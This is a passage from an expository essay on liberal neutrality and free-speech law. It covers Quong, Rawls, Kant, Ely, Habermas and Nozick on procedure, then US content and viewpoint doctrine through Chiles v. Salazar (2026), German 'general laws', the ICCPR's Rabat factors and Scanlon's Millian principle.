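Quong's own answer depends on two kinds of disagreement. In one example, Tony and Sara disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony appeals to religious freedom and Sara to equality of opportunity. Each accepts that the other has given a good reason but thinks it weighs less. Quong calls this a justificatory disagreement. Mike and Sara disagree about recreational drugs. Mike appeals to the word of God, while Sara is an atheist who thinks an act cannot be wrong if it harms nobody else. They share no premises from which to argue, so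 their disagreement is foundational. If Sara loses a vote to Tony, the resulting law still rests on a value she holds, which is not true if she loses to Mike.

Quong thinks that reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory, while those about the good life are almost always foundational. The first claim is true by definition, because he counts people as reasonable only if they share the ideal of society as a fair system of cooperation, as he explained in 3:16 AM's *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*.

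Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much else reasonable people must share. Suppose Alice and Rob both believe in freedom and equality, but Alice thinks privacy at work is an important value and Rob denies that it is a value at all. If this counts as a justificatory disagreement, Rob may lose a vote to a law whose basis he rejects. Alice can remind him that they agree on more general values, but people who disagree about the good life could also share those values and put their remaining differences to a vote. If reasonable people must instead share every specific value in a dispute, many ordinary arguments about justice become foundational disagreements, on which the state may not act. Requiring people only to give each value a plausible weight does not help much, because Sara might object more strongly to Tony's weighting than to somebody else's religious premise.

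Quong's answer therefore shows that his position is consistent, but it offers little to people he doesn't consider reasonable. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* extends the doubt to reciprocity, the commitment behind the demand that coercion be justifiable to others, because reasonable people may disagree about reciprocity too.

Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, gives a historical example. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas wanted each American territory to vote on slavery while the federal government took no position on its morality. Sandel asks how a liberal who sets aside controversial moral views can avoid siding with Douglas. A follower of Rawls can reply that slavery violates the equality of citizens, so nobody needs a theory of the good life to condemn it. But many Americans in 1858 denied that this equality extended to slaves, so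 a liberal who opposes Douglas has to say they were wrong.

### When a fair procedure is enough

A state might try to avoid these arguments by letting a fair procedure decide. Quong rejects this approach for questions about the good life because it would give the losing side only a procedural reason to accept the result. He considers the approach majoritarian, not liberal. But some procedures seem to make their own results fair.

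Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to achieve it. For example, if several men want equal slices of a cake and the man who cuts it has to take the last piece, he will cut it equally, because otherwise the others will leave him the smallest slice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. There is an independent standard, that a court should convict only the guilty, but no procedure guarantees this. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, whatever each of them holds at the end is fair, even if one has won everything.

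Only pure procedural justice accepts whatever the procedure yields. It requires people to actually follow the procedure, because almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, and a thief cannot defend his wealth by saying he might have won it. It also requires a fair starting point. Rawls assumed that nobody cheats, everyone bets voluntarily, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. He thought income distribution could be a matter of pure procedure only in a society that already had a just constitution and just economic institutions. His use of procedure therefore depends on a great deal of substantive justice.

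### Kant's deposit

Anyone who hopes that a form or procedure can replace substantive values faces a dilemma. If the procedure contains no such values, it may settle nothing, and if it does settle something, somebody may have built the values in. G. W. F. Hegel raised the first objection against Immanuel Kant's moral theory, calling it empty.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagined a man who has resolved to increase his wealth by every safe means. The man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant asked whether there could be a universal law that people may deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove it. He thought such a law would destroy itself, because nobody would make deposits any more. Hegel asked what is contradictory about a world without deposits. Keeping the money is contradictory only if we already assume that there ought to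 be property, and Kant's test does not show that there ought to be.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in 1985 that the contradiction lies in the man's own plan. He wants to profit from a deposit, so he needs people to trust one another enough to make deposits. If everyone followed his rule, his plan would fail. Korsgaard can say this without assuming that property is good, because the man himself relies on property.

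Her reply works well against people who exploit a practice that they need others to respect. It works less well against a revolutionary who keeps what others deposit with him in order to destroy private property, since he would be delighted if everyone did the same. It also doesn't explain why the man should care whether other people could follow his rule. A Kantian can plausibly answer that all rational agents have equal standing and that he has no right to make an exception of himself, but this is a substantive claim about equality.

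### Process in the American constitution

American judges can strike down laws that elected legislators have passed, and critics complain that they use this power to impose their own values. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978), John Hart Ely tried to show how judges could avoid this. The article grew into *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), one of the best-known books on the American constitution. Ely argued that courts should leave most choices between values to voters and supervise the process by which voters make them. In his view, judges should keep political debate and elections open and stop majorities from unfairly denying minorities the benefits they give themselves.

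He developed these ideas from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on the interstate sale of filled milk, but suggested in the footnote that judges might look harder at laws that obstruct the political process or reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities".

Ely used *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) to show how a judge can protect outsiders without deciding what policy is best. Maryland had taxed the operations of banks it had not chartered, chiefly the Bank of the United States. The Supreme Court struck down the tax but said the state could still tax the bank's land along with all other land in Maryland. Either tax could have ruined the bank at a high enough rate, but a land tax that high would also have ruined Maryland's own landowners, who would have voted out the legislators responsible. The bank had few such allies against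 a tax on outside banks. So the court could protect it by insisting on equal treatment, without choosing the right tax rate.

Ely read most of the constitution in this way. It defines treason narrowly, for example, which makes it harder for rulers to call their critics traitors. He conceded that the clause protecting contracts might express a substantive value. But he thought the few attempts to fix particular values in the constitution had failed, either because they were repealed or because judges interpreted them away. Prohibition of alcohol, added in 1919 and repealed in 1933, fits his account.

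Laurence Tribe replied in 1980 that the constitution's protections for religion and private property and its ban on slavery are not merely rules of procedure. He also argued that nobody can identify a fair process without substantive views about who should take part and which groups deserve protection. Burglars, for instance, are an unpopular minority who lose in every legislature. Ely could answer that laws against burglary obviously protect people's homes, whereas laws that disadvantage racial minorities often express hostility. But a judge in 1980 who considered a law against gay sex had to decide whether its supporters were prejudiced or had a legitimate moral objection, and he could not learn that from the voting process alone. *The Unbearable Lightness of Process* (Witt 2024) reports Tribe's conclusion that theories of process could not end the disputes over substance that had led to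 them.

Ely had anticipated part of this criticism. In a footnote to his article, he accepted that someone might call participation a value, but argued that courts should enforce it because the constitution is mainly concerned with it, because it supports democracy and because judges, as political outsiders, are well placed to protect it. This makes his theory a claim about how courts and voters should divide their work, which is reasonable but not neutral. Dorf, in *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, still considered Ely's the most perceptive justification of modern constitutional law, although critics had found it both too limited and too sweeping. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) doubt that Ely's continuing influence comes from his procedural defence of judicial review at all.

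### The rules of a fair discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to find the values behind fair procedures in the act of arguing. According to his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected by it could agree to it in a suitable discussion. Anyone who can speak and act may join this discussion, question or introduce any claim, and express their needs, and nobody may stop them by force or pressure. Habermas does not specify in advance which norms they should adopt.

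These rules look like egalitarian politics in disguise. A nobleman who thinks that peasants have no business discussing the law will reject the first rule and any norms that depend on it. Habermas replied that anyone who seriously tries to convince others has already accepted the rules. It would be absurd to say, "We silenced the people who disagreed, and so convinced ourselves that we were right." By this reasoning, the nobleman contradicts himself if he argues for his view.

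But the nobleman can argue with other noblemen and give the peasants orders. Albrecht Wellmer objected in 1986 that rules of argument require people to consider relevant objections, which is different from a moral duty to let every affected person speak. Habermas answered that nobody can refuse altogether to give and accept reasons without withdrawing from ordinary human life. This may be true, but the nobleman only wants to choose whom he reasons with. Seyla Benhabib, who defends a version of discourse ethics, accepts that its rules presuppose universal respect and equal rights to take part, and treats these as substantive moral commitments. This seems the better defence, although it gives up on deriving equality from procedure alone.

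Habermas later extended his theory to law and democracy. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms* observed that his preference for procedure is compatible with courts that have powers much like those in America, and that Dworkin's more substantive theory does not require such courts.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a way to avoid choosing one way of life for everyone. He asks readers to think of people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Yogi Berra, and doubts that one kind of community would be best for all of them. He therefore imagines a framework in which people can found and join whatever communities they like. The framework is libertarian, but its communities need not be. One might ban private property, and another might censor books or require daily prayer. A central authority protects the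 communities from one another and enforces each person's right to leave.

The framework passes the substitution test for communities, since it permits a commune and a monastery on the same terms. Its effects would still be unequal, because a way of life that depends on everyone taking part could not survive if enough people left. It also puts an individual's wish to leave above a community's wish to keep her, which a community that considers apostasy a crime would not regard as neutral.

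Much then depends on what counts as being able to leave. A child does not choose the community in which she grows up and cannot leave it on her own. Nozick admitted that children raise difficult problems. He thought somebody must ensure that they learn about other ways of life, but recognised that parents might not want them to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children, some of whom might have wanted to become pianists or astronauts. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that girls in traditional communities often have the least chance of leaving, because they receive less schooling and marry young. If exit requires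 an education that prepares children for life elsewhere, the central authority will have to overrule some parents about what their children learn.

Adults may be unable to afford to leave their community. A Manitoba colony of Hutterites, a Christian group whose members hold property in common, expelled several men for joining another church. The men asked for a share of the colony's assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) because the men had agreed to own nothing individually. They lost their homes and everything they had worked for. Chandran Kukathas, who defends a society of largely self-governing communities, replies that a person can be free to leave even if she loses a great deal by leaving. She is free in the sense that nobody prevents her, but a woman with no savings, no trade and nowhere to sleep may stay in a community she hates, so her staying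 is poor evidence that she accepts its rules.

A poor person also needs somewhere to go. Nozick's communities may refuse newcomers, and in his idealised starting model, they compete for members by offering them roughly what they contribute. Someone who is ill or unskilled might get no offers. A government could pay for her to move and require some community to accept her, but Nozick's minimal state could not raise the money, because he thought taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour.

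## How law separates content, viewpoint and manner

A constitutional guarantee of free speech leaves judges to decide whether a town may limit the size of a church's signs or whether the police may stop a particular march. American courts have developed the most elaborate rules for these decisions. Under these rules, judges mostly look at how a law picks out the speech it restricts, rather than at whether the message is good or bad.

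### Four questions in American law

When a law restricts speech that the First Amendment covers, a judge works through four questions:

1. Is the law content-based? It is if it treats speech differently because of its subject or message, or if legislators passed it because they disliked the message.
2. If so, is it also viewpoint-based, favouring one side over another?
3. Does the speech fall into an unprotected category? The Supreme Court recognises only a few, such as fraud, defamation, incitement and fighting words, and it requires each to have a long history.
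4. How strictly should the judge examine the law?

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it nearly always fails. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, which the opticians' rule survived, the law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

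| Kind of law | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Content-neutral | A limit on the volume of loudspeakers | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Content-based, viewpoint-neutral | A ban on all leaflets about abortion | Strict scrutiny, with many exceptions |
| Viewpoint-based | A ban on leaflets against the war | Strict scrutiny, and almost certain defeat |
| Ban on a whole unprotected category | A ban on all fighting words | The category's own, usually easier, test |

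*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) shows how rigid these rules can be. Gilbert, Arizona, regulated outdoor signs by content and allowed political signs to be much larger than signs directing people to an event. A pastor whose church had no permanent building needed directional signs to guide people to Sunday services. Nobody showed that the town disliked churches, but the Court applied strict scrutiny because the restrictions depended on a sign's content, regardless of the town's motive. All nine justices agreed that the restrictions were invalid, but some thought strict scrutiny unnecessary because, as Justice Elena Kagan wrote, the restrictions failed even "the laugh test".

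Seven years later, the Court had to classify a rule in Austin, Texas, that allowed digital signs only if they advertised something on the same premises. A restaurant could put its daily specials on a digital sign in its own car park, but not on one ten miles away. An inspector has to read a sign to apply this rule, but the majority called the rule content-neutral because the words mattered only for working out a location. The dissenters understandably could not see how this fitted with *Reed*.

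### A burning cross in St. Paul

*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) tested whether a city may ban hate speech if the ban covers only speech it could have banned anyway. According to the city, early on 21 June 1990, seventeen-year-old Robert Viktora and several other teenagers taped broken chair legs into a cross and burned it inside the fenced yard of a Black family who lived across the street from him. As WashU's *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* points out, prosecutors could have charged him with arson, which carried up to five years in prison. They instead used two other laws, including the city's Bias-Motivated Crime Ordinance. The ordinance made it a crime to display a symbol, such as a burning cross or a swastika, that one had reason to know would arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" in others on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender.

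A trial judge dismissed the charge because the ordinance restricted too much speech and did so based on content. The Minnesota Supreme Court reinstated it by interpreting the ordinance to cover only fighting words. The US Supreme Court had defined these in 1942 as words that inflict injury by their utterance or tend to provoke an immediate breach of the peace. The US Supreme Court accepted the Minnesota court's interpretation but still struck down the ordinance. All nine justices agreed on the result, but only four joined Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion.

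Scalia agreed that a city may ban all fighting words. In his view, the problem with them is how they convey an idea, rather than the idea itself, and he compared them to a noisy sound truck. A city may silence all sound trucks, but it may not silence only those that play Republican speeches. Similarly, a government may ban libel, but it may not ban only libel that criticises the government. So the "unprotected" categories do receive some protection. The First Amendment allows a government to ban a whole category, but not to ban only the speech within it that expresses ideas officials dislike.

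A government may ban only part of a bannable category of speech if its reason for choosing that part is the reason the whole category can be banned. For example, Congress may specifically outlaw threats against the president, because the reasons for banning threats, such as the fear and disruption they cause, apply with special force to him. But it may not outlaw only threats that mention his policy on aid to inner cities.

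Scalia thought St. Paul had made the forbidden kind of choice. The ordinance punished fighting words about race or religion but not equally vicious ones about someone's politics, union membership or homosexuality. He argued that it also favoured one side, since a man could hold up a sign calling all anti-Catholic bigots misbegotten, but not one calling all papists misbegotten. The city said it needed the ordinance to protect groups that had long faced discrimination. Scalia agreed that this interest was compelling, but held that a ban on all fighting words would have served it just as well. In his view, the narrower ban only added a display of the city's special hostility towards particular ideas.

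The other four justices would have struck down the ordinance only because it was overbroad. They thought the ordinance, even as the Minnesota court had interpreted it, could punish expression that merely hurt people's feelings. They had no objection to a more careful ban on racist fighting words. Justice Byron White argued that if a whole category of speech is worthless enough to ban, so is every part of it. He found it strange that a city worried about racial attacks would have to ban more speech than it wanted to. In his concurrence, Justice Harry Blackmun saw no free speech value in letting "hoodlums" drive minorities from their homes with burning crosses, but "great harm" in stopping the city from specifically punishing race-based fighting words.

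White overlooks why a partial ban can be worse than a complete one. Libel may be worthless, but a law against libelling only the governing party would help that party win elections. It is less clear whether St. Paul's ordinance was similar. Justice John Paul Stevens denied that it favored one side, because it stopped everyone from using fighting words based on race or religion. The substitution test can support either Stevens or Scalia, depending on what we swap. Stevens compared one race with another, and the ordinance still applies if we replace an insult to Black people with an equally vicious one to white people. Scalia compared racists with their opponents, and the ordinance does not apply if we replace the same insult with one to racists.

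Stevens and Scalia also disagreed about harm. Stevens thought that race-based threats can do more damage to a victim and a community than other threats, which would make them like threats against the president. Scalia answered that racist fighting words differ from others in the idea they convey, and a city may not punish an idea. But in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court let a state ban burning a cross to intimidate someone. Burning crosses had long signalled that violence was coming, so Virginia had singled out an especially frightening kind of threat. Its law, unlike St. Paul's, did not specify what the threat must be about.

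### Content-based laws that survive

American judges often describe content neutrality as fundamental to free speech, but Kozel argued in *Content Under Pressure* (2022) that they do not treat it that way in their decisions. He found that courts uphold content-based laws in many settings, as long as the government does not favour one viewpoint.

Some of his examples involve public property. Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government restricts topics in a park or on a pavement, because people have traditionally used these places for open debate. But a courthouse or a polling station exists for other purposes. A city may reserve an auditorium for plays, and a university may lend rooms only to student groups. In such places, officials may restrict speech by subject if the restriction is reasonable and does not favour a viewpoint.

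The unprotected categories also depend on content, since nobody can tell whether a statement is defamatory without knowing what it says. Advertising receives less protection than political speech. The government may punish a seller's misleading claims about a product, but generally not misleading claims about religion or philosophy. It may also ban an advertisement for something illegal, although people may advocate breaking the law within broad limits.

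Kozel gives the example of two laws on where adult cinemas could open. In the 1970s, Detroit stopped them from clustering together, and Renton, in Washington State, later kept them away from homes, schools and churches. Officials had to know what films a cinema showed before they could apply either law. Yet the Supreme Court upheld both, and treated Renton's as content-neutral because the city was worried about "secondary effects" such as crime and falling property values. Justice Anthony Kennedy later called this description "something of a fiction". Kozel concludes more generally that the justices don't much mind a content-based law when they are confident that officials are not trying to suppress an idea.

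On Kozel's account, content matters mainly as evidence about viewpoint. This explains the cases better than *Reed* does, but it may underestimate the danger of banning a topic. If a government at war forbids all discussion of the war, it silences supporters and opponents equally, but the ban favors its policy because the war continues. Kozel can reply that judges should apply strict scrutiny to such a law because it looks like an attempt to protect official policy. But judges would then have to guess at motives, which *Reed* was meant to make unnecessary.

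His approach also puts more weight on the line between a subject and a viewpoint, which judges sometimes draw in different places. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), a university paid the printing costs of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine, under a rule excluding any publication that mainly promoted a belief about a deity or ultimate reality. The dissenting justices thought the rule excluded a subject, since it applied to atheist tracts as well as Christian ones. The majority replied that religion is also a perspective from which people discuss other subjects, such as racism, and that silencing several perspectives is no better than silencing one. It therefore held that the university had discriminated by viewpoint.

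Two trademark cases are easier to reconcile with Kozel's view. The trademark office refused to register the name of The Slants, an Asian American rock band, because the law excluded marks that disparage people. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court held that this exclusion was viewpoint discrimination, since the office would register a flattering name but not an insulting one. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), it upheld a rule against registering a living person's name without consent, which had blocked the slogan "Trump Too Small". That rule depended on content, but it would also have blocked "Trump Is Great", and trademark law had long restricted the use of names.

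### Is neutrality a recent principle?

Courts have claimed to require neutrality towards content, but they have never done so consistently. The Supreme Court gave a well-known statement of the rule in 1972, when it struck down a Chicago ordinance that banned picketing near schools but exempted labour disputes. The legal scholar Jud Campbell argued in *The Emergence of Neutrality* (2022) that the principle is modern. Americans of the founding era thought of speech as a natural right that legislatures could regulate for the public good, and for a long time judges saw nothing wrong with punishing speech because it was blasphemous or immoral.

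Genevieve Lakier replied in *A Counter-History of First Amendment Neutrality* (2022) that concern about officials discriminating between opinions is much older than Campbell's account suggests. Some nineteenth-century cases support her. In 1886, for example, the Michigan Supreme Court freed a member of the Salvation Army who had marched through Grand Rapids without the mayor's consent. The judges objected that the city's rule let the mayor allow some processions and forbid others as he pleased.

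Campbell and Lakier may both be partly right, because a judge can object to a mayor who favours one church's parade and still think the state should ban obscene books. Campbell's case seems stronger on neutrality towards content in general, and Lakier's on suspicion of officials who pick sides. Their dispute matters in practice because the Supreme Court now looks to history to decide which categories of speech are unprotected. A judge who applied the same historical test to the neutrality rule would need something like Lakier's account to keep it.

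### Talk therapy and the law in 2026

In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld two laws against First Amendment challenges by applying intermediate rather than strict scrutiny. *TikTok v. Garland* concerned a law that would close the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but called the law content-neutral, because Congress was trying to keep data about Americans from China's government. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. That law depended on content, but the majority reasoned that the state may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was only incidental. Three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

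The U.S. Supreme Court considered viewpoint in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. A 2019 Colorado law bars licensed counsellors from any attempt to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, which it calls "conversion therapy". It expressly allows them to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses no drugs or physical techniques, wanted to help young clients who came to her hoping to reduce same-sex attractions or feel at ease with their bodies. She did not challenge the ban on physical treatments. Two lower courts ruled against her, holding that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so it had to pass only rational-basis review.

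The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that this was the wrong test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles only talks to her clients, and that calling her talk a "treatment" does not turn it into conduct. He also found that the law favored one viewpoint, since it let her encourage a client's transition but not help him become comfortable with his sex. Colorado argued that states had long regulated substandard care. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws traditionally concerned a professional's qualifications, not her opinions, and that a malpractice claim requires proof that a breach of duty injured someone, whereas Colorado could take away Chiles's licence without proving any injury.

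*Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* (Howe, 2026) reports that the Court returned the case to the lower courts for strict scrutiny rather than striking down the law, but strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, called the case a textbook example of viewpoint discrimination and wrote that a "mirror image" law, forbidding counsellors to affirm a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity, would be just as suspect. This is in effect the substitution test, and it is hard to see how Colorado's law could pass it. But she added that a content-based, viewpoint-neutral law about therapy would raise a harder question.

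Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the comparison with political debate was a mistake. Colorado and 25 other states had banned the therapy because of a broad medical consensus that it is ineffective and harmful, and she saw no evidence that Colorado was trying to suppress an idea. Medical standards do treat opposing advice differently. A doctor may lose his licence for telling a diabetic to stop taking insulin, but not for telling him to continue. Gorsuch's reply about malpractice covers the doctor whose patient falls ill, but it is less helpful to a state that wants to stop bad advice before anyone is hurt. Under Jackson's position, however, a legislature that disliked an opinion could declare it substandard care.

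A SCOTUSblog columnist contrasted *Chiles* with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Court upheld Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming treatment for minors and stressed that judges should defer to legislatures on medical questions. The columnist conceded that the First Amendment was not at issue in *Skrmetti*, because Tennessee had banned drugs and surgery, not conversation. But the Court gave far more deference in *Skrmetti* than in *Chiles* to a legislature's claim that a treatment harms children. In the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, Bard called the decision the first to use the First Amendment to apply strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy.

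In August 2026, the ruling led a federal court to revive a challenge to a similar law in Washington State, according to Christianity Daily's *Washington Therapist’s Case Against Counseling Ban Reopened After Supreme Court Decision*. A viewpoint-based law now faces strict scrutiny even if it applies only to licensed professionals. A content-based law that favours no viewpoint also faces strict scrutiny in principle, but there are many exceptions, and the Supreme Court has not decided how they apply to what therapists and doctors say to patients.

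### Germany's general laws

Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, protects the right to express opinions but allows it to be limited by "general laws", by laws that protect young people and by the right to personal honour. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a law is general if it is not aimed at a particular opinion but protects an interest that deserves protection regardless of anyone's opinions. A law against insults can therefore be general, even though a judge has to consider the words, because it protects socialists and conservatives from each other's insults. The requirement that a law be general is closer to viewpoint neutrality than to content neutrality.

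A general law does not automatically override free speech. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic Nazi film *Jud Süß*. The film companies sued under a general provision of civil law, and a court ordered Lüth to stop. Germany's Constitutional Court overturned the order in 1958, ruling that judges must interpret even general laws in light of the importance of free speech. German judges therefore often weigh speech against other interests case by case, while American judges rely more on fixed categories.

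The hardest test of the requirement came from Wunsiedel, a small Bavarian town where Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, was buried. Neo-Nazis regularly marched there in his memory. In 2005 the German parliament made it a crime to publicly approve of, glorify or justify Nazi rule in a way that disturbs the public peace and violates the dignity of the victims. The authorities used this law to ban that year's march. Its organiser, the lawyer Jürgen Rieger, challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court. He died a few days before its decision in November 2009, but the judges ruled anyway because the question was important.

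The judges began by accepting his main point, that the provision was not a general law because it applied only to opinions about one historical regime. It would not have covered a rally that glorified Stalin's terror. They also held that the state could not avoid the requirement by calling the provision a law that protects honour, because such laws must also be neutral between opinions. On the ordinary reading of Article 5, the provision was therefore unconstitutional.

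The judges nevertheless upheld it by recognising an unwritten exception for laws against endorsing the Nazi regime of 1933 to 1945. They reasoned that the regime had caused suffering on a scale that ordinary categories cannot capture, and that Germans had designed the Basic Law largely as its opposite. Praising the regime in Germany therefore differs from expressing other opinions, because it attacks the identity of the political community and can frighten people the regime persecuted. The judges concluded that the framers could not have meant Article 5's ban on special laws to cover such laws.

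They kept the exception narrow. The Basic Law does not generally ban Nazi ideas, and the state may not punish an opinion merely because it is repugnant or might poison the intellectual climate. It may act only when speech goes beyond influencing people's minds and threatens the peace, for example by intimidating others or encouraging violence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court used the exception to uphold a conviction for denying the Holocaust. On the same day, it overturned a conviction for playing down Nazi crimes because the lower courts had not shown that the statements endangered the peace.

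Victims of another dictatorship could ask for an exception too. The Constitutional Court answered that Nazi rule was unique, which may be true but is a judgement about history that does not follow from neutrality. The judges at least admitted that they were making an exception. They could have stretched the term "general law" to cover the provision, as the American justices had stretched "content-neutral" to cover Renton's cinemas, but that would have weakened the requirement in every later case.

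### The international standard

Germany made an exception for one kind of speech, but international law requires states to ban some speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United Nations adopted in 1966, protects freedom of expression in Article 19. States may restrict it only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, holds that a ban under Article 20 must also meet the conditions of Article 19.

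Article 20 does not define hatred, and governments have punished critics and religious minorities in its name. In 2012, experts brought together by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which recommends a high threshold for criminal punishment. It is not binding. Courts should consider six factors:

- the social and political context;
- the speaker's position or status;
- whether the speaker intended to incite an audience against a group, since negligence or recklessness is not enough;
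- the content and form of the speech;
- how widely the speech spread;
- how likely it was to cause harm, and how soon.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, adapted these factors in 2021 to assess Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. He had praised the rioters at the US Capitol during the riot. The board considered the tension after the election, his authority as president and his tens of millions of followers. It said it could not be sure of his intentions, but thought he should have known that his words risked encouraging violence. It upheld the suspension, though not its indefinite length.

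Most of the Rabat factors concern circumstances, such as who speaks and to whom, which a content-free value can take into account. But they apply only to advocacy of hatred, which someone has to identify by its message. Article 20 treats hatred of Christians the same as hatred of Muslims, but it treats hatred of either group differently from friendship towards that group. Scalia and Stevens disagreed over this same distinction. The United States ratified the covenant in June 1992, two weeks before the decision in *R.A.V.*, with a reservation that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

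## Whether the limits of free speech can be drawn without judging content

Officials have to read a threat or a libel before they can punish it, but a judge doesn't need to assess the writer's politics to establish that a letter demands money under threat of death. Perhaps all the limits of free speech could work this way, with officials reading messages but never ruling on whether they are good or true. The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Kramer each proposed a principle of this kind, but Stanley Fish and Larry Alexander think no such principle can succeed.

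### Scanlon's excluded reasons

In 1972 Scanlon published a theory of free expression based on what he called the Millian principle, after Mill. The principle does not list messages that governments must allow. It lists two kinds of harm that a government may not use to justify a legal restriction on speech. Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, quotes both clauses, which in plain words are:

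- harm that consists in people coming to believe something false because of what someone said;
- harm from acts that people commit only because someone's speech led them to think the acts worth committing.

Suppose a pamphlet convinces a reader that the rich stole their wealth and that burgling them is therefore fair, and he burgles a house. The police may arrest him, but the state may not ban the pamphlet for spreading a false theory of property or for persuading him. The state may still stop the author from handing out copies in the middle of a busy road, because that restricts only the manner of expression. The same rules would apply to a pamphlet defending property, so the principle passes the substitution test for opinions.

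Scanlon argued from Kant's moral philosophy that a state has only those powers that its citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as autonomous and rational. Such citizens decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They know they will make mistakes, but they would not let the state prevent those mistakes by controlling what they hear. Scanlon meant this as a limit on the state's authority. He thought it was far from establishing a right that is violated whenever someone lacks information she needs for a decision.

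Scanlon had to account for a person who wants to publish a recipe for home-made nerve gas. A reader who uses the recipe may have already wanted to kill people and lacked only the method. Scanlon therefore worded his principle to protect arguments for harmful acts but not technical means of committing them. Under this principle, a state may ban the recipe but not an essay in favour of gassing a city, although most people would find the essay more repugnant. So the limit does not depend on whether people dislike the message. But the same reaction might appear in a chemistry textbook, and an official deciding whether to ban the textbook would have to weigh its value to students against the danger. Godfrey-Smith finds it notable that Scanlon needed "some footwork" here, and thinks that military secrets raise the same problem.

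False advertising was a more serious problem for Scanlon's principle. If a company sells a useless tonic as a cure for arthritis, the customer is harmed because she believes the false claim and spends money on the tonic. The principle barred governments from restricting speech to prevent harms of this kind. In 1978 Scanlon conceded that laws against deceptive advertising, and the ban on cigarette advertising on American television, were hard to reconcile with it. The principle was also too permissive about libel.

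Scanlon gave two reasons for treating false advertisements differently from false political or religious claims. Claims about products can be judged by fairly clear standards of truth, and a government is less partisan between competing firms than between creeds. Both reasons concern how far people can trust officials to judge, and neither implies that a belief about tonics matters less than a belief about God. Scanlon also came to doubt the structure of his theory. He asked why people should bear *unlimited* costs for free expression as long as the costs were of his two kinds. In his later work, a right to free expression is one possible result of weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders.

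Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. Godfrey-Smith drops the Kantian theory of authority but keeps the idea that making up one's own mind has a special status, and he applies it to universities and social norms as well as to the state. He makes an exception for commerce, where sellers' incentives change how discussion works. When he presented the idea at Berkeley, several people objected that academic books are also for sale. He replied that copyright already treats books as a special case and that less protection is not the same as none, but he admits he is unsure. He would also make an exception for malicious and demonstrably false attacks on a person's reputation. He can see the justification for an exception for narrowly defined hate speech, but he prefers the American approach because people tend to stretch the category.

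A friend asked Godfrey-Smith whether he would let a government ban deliberate political lies if someone invented a reliable way to detect insincerity. He answered that perhaps he would have to, because lying undermines the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. He opposes such bans in practice because insincerity is hard to detect and the people judging it often have interests at stake. His protection for political liars therefore depends on officials being unable to judge sincerity reliably and impartially, and it serves honest reflection, which is a substantive value. He treats honest mistakes differently because he thinks everyone, including the authorities, is "groping forward" on difficult questions.

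He also concedes that open discussion is a means to thinking for oneself and can sometimes fail to serve that end, which makes it hard to dismiss those who want to balance free speech against its harms. He would still avoid case-by-case balancing where possible, partly because he distrusts the people who would do it. The philosopher Joshua Cohen is more optimistic about balancing. He argues that it would support strong protection of speech in many circumstances, because powerful people dislike criticism and vague rules about speech tend to work against the poor and weak.

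### Kramer's independent wrongs

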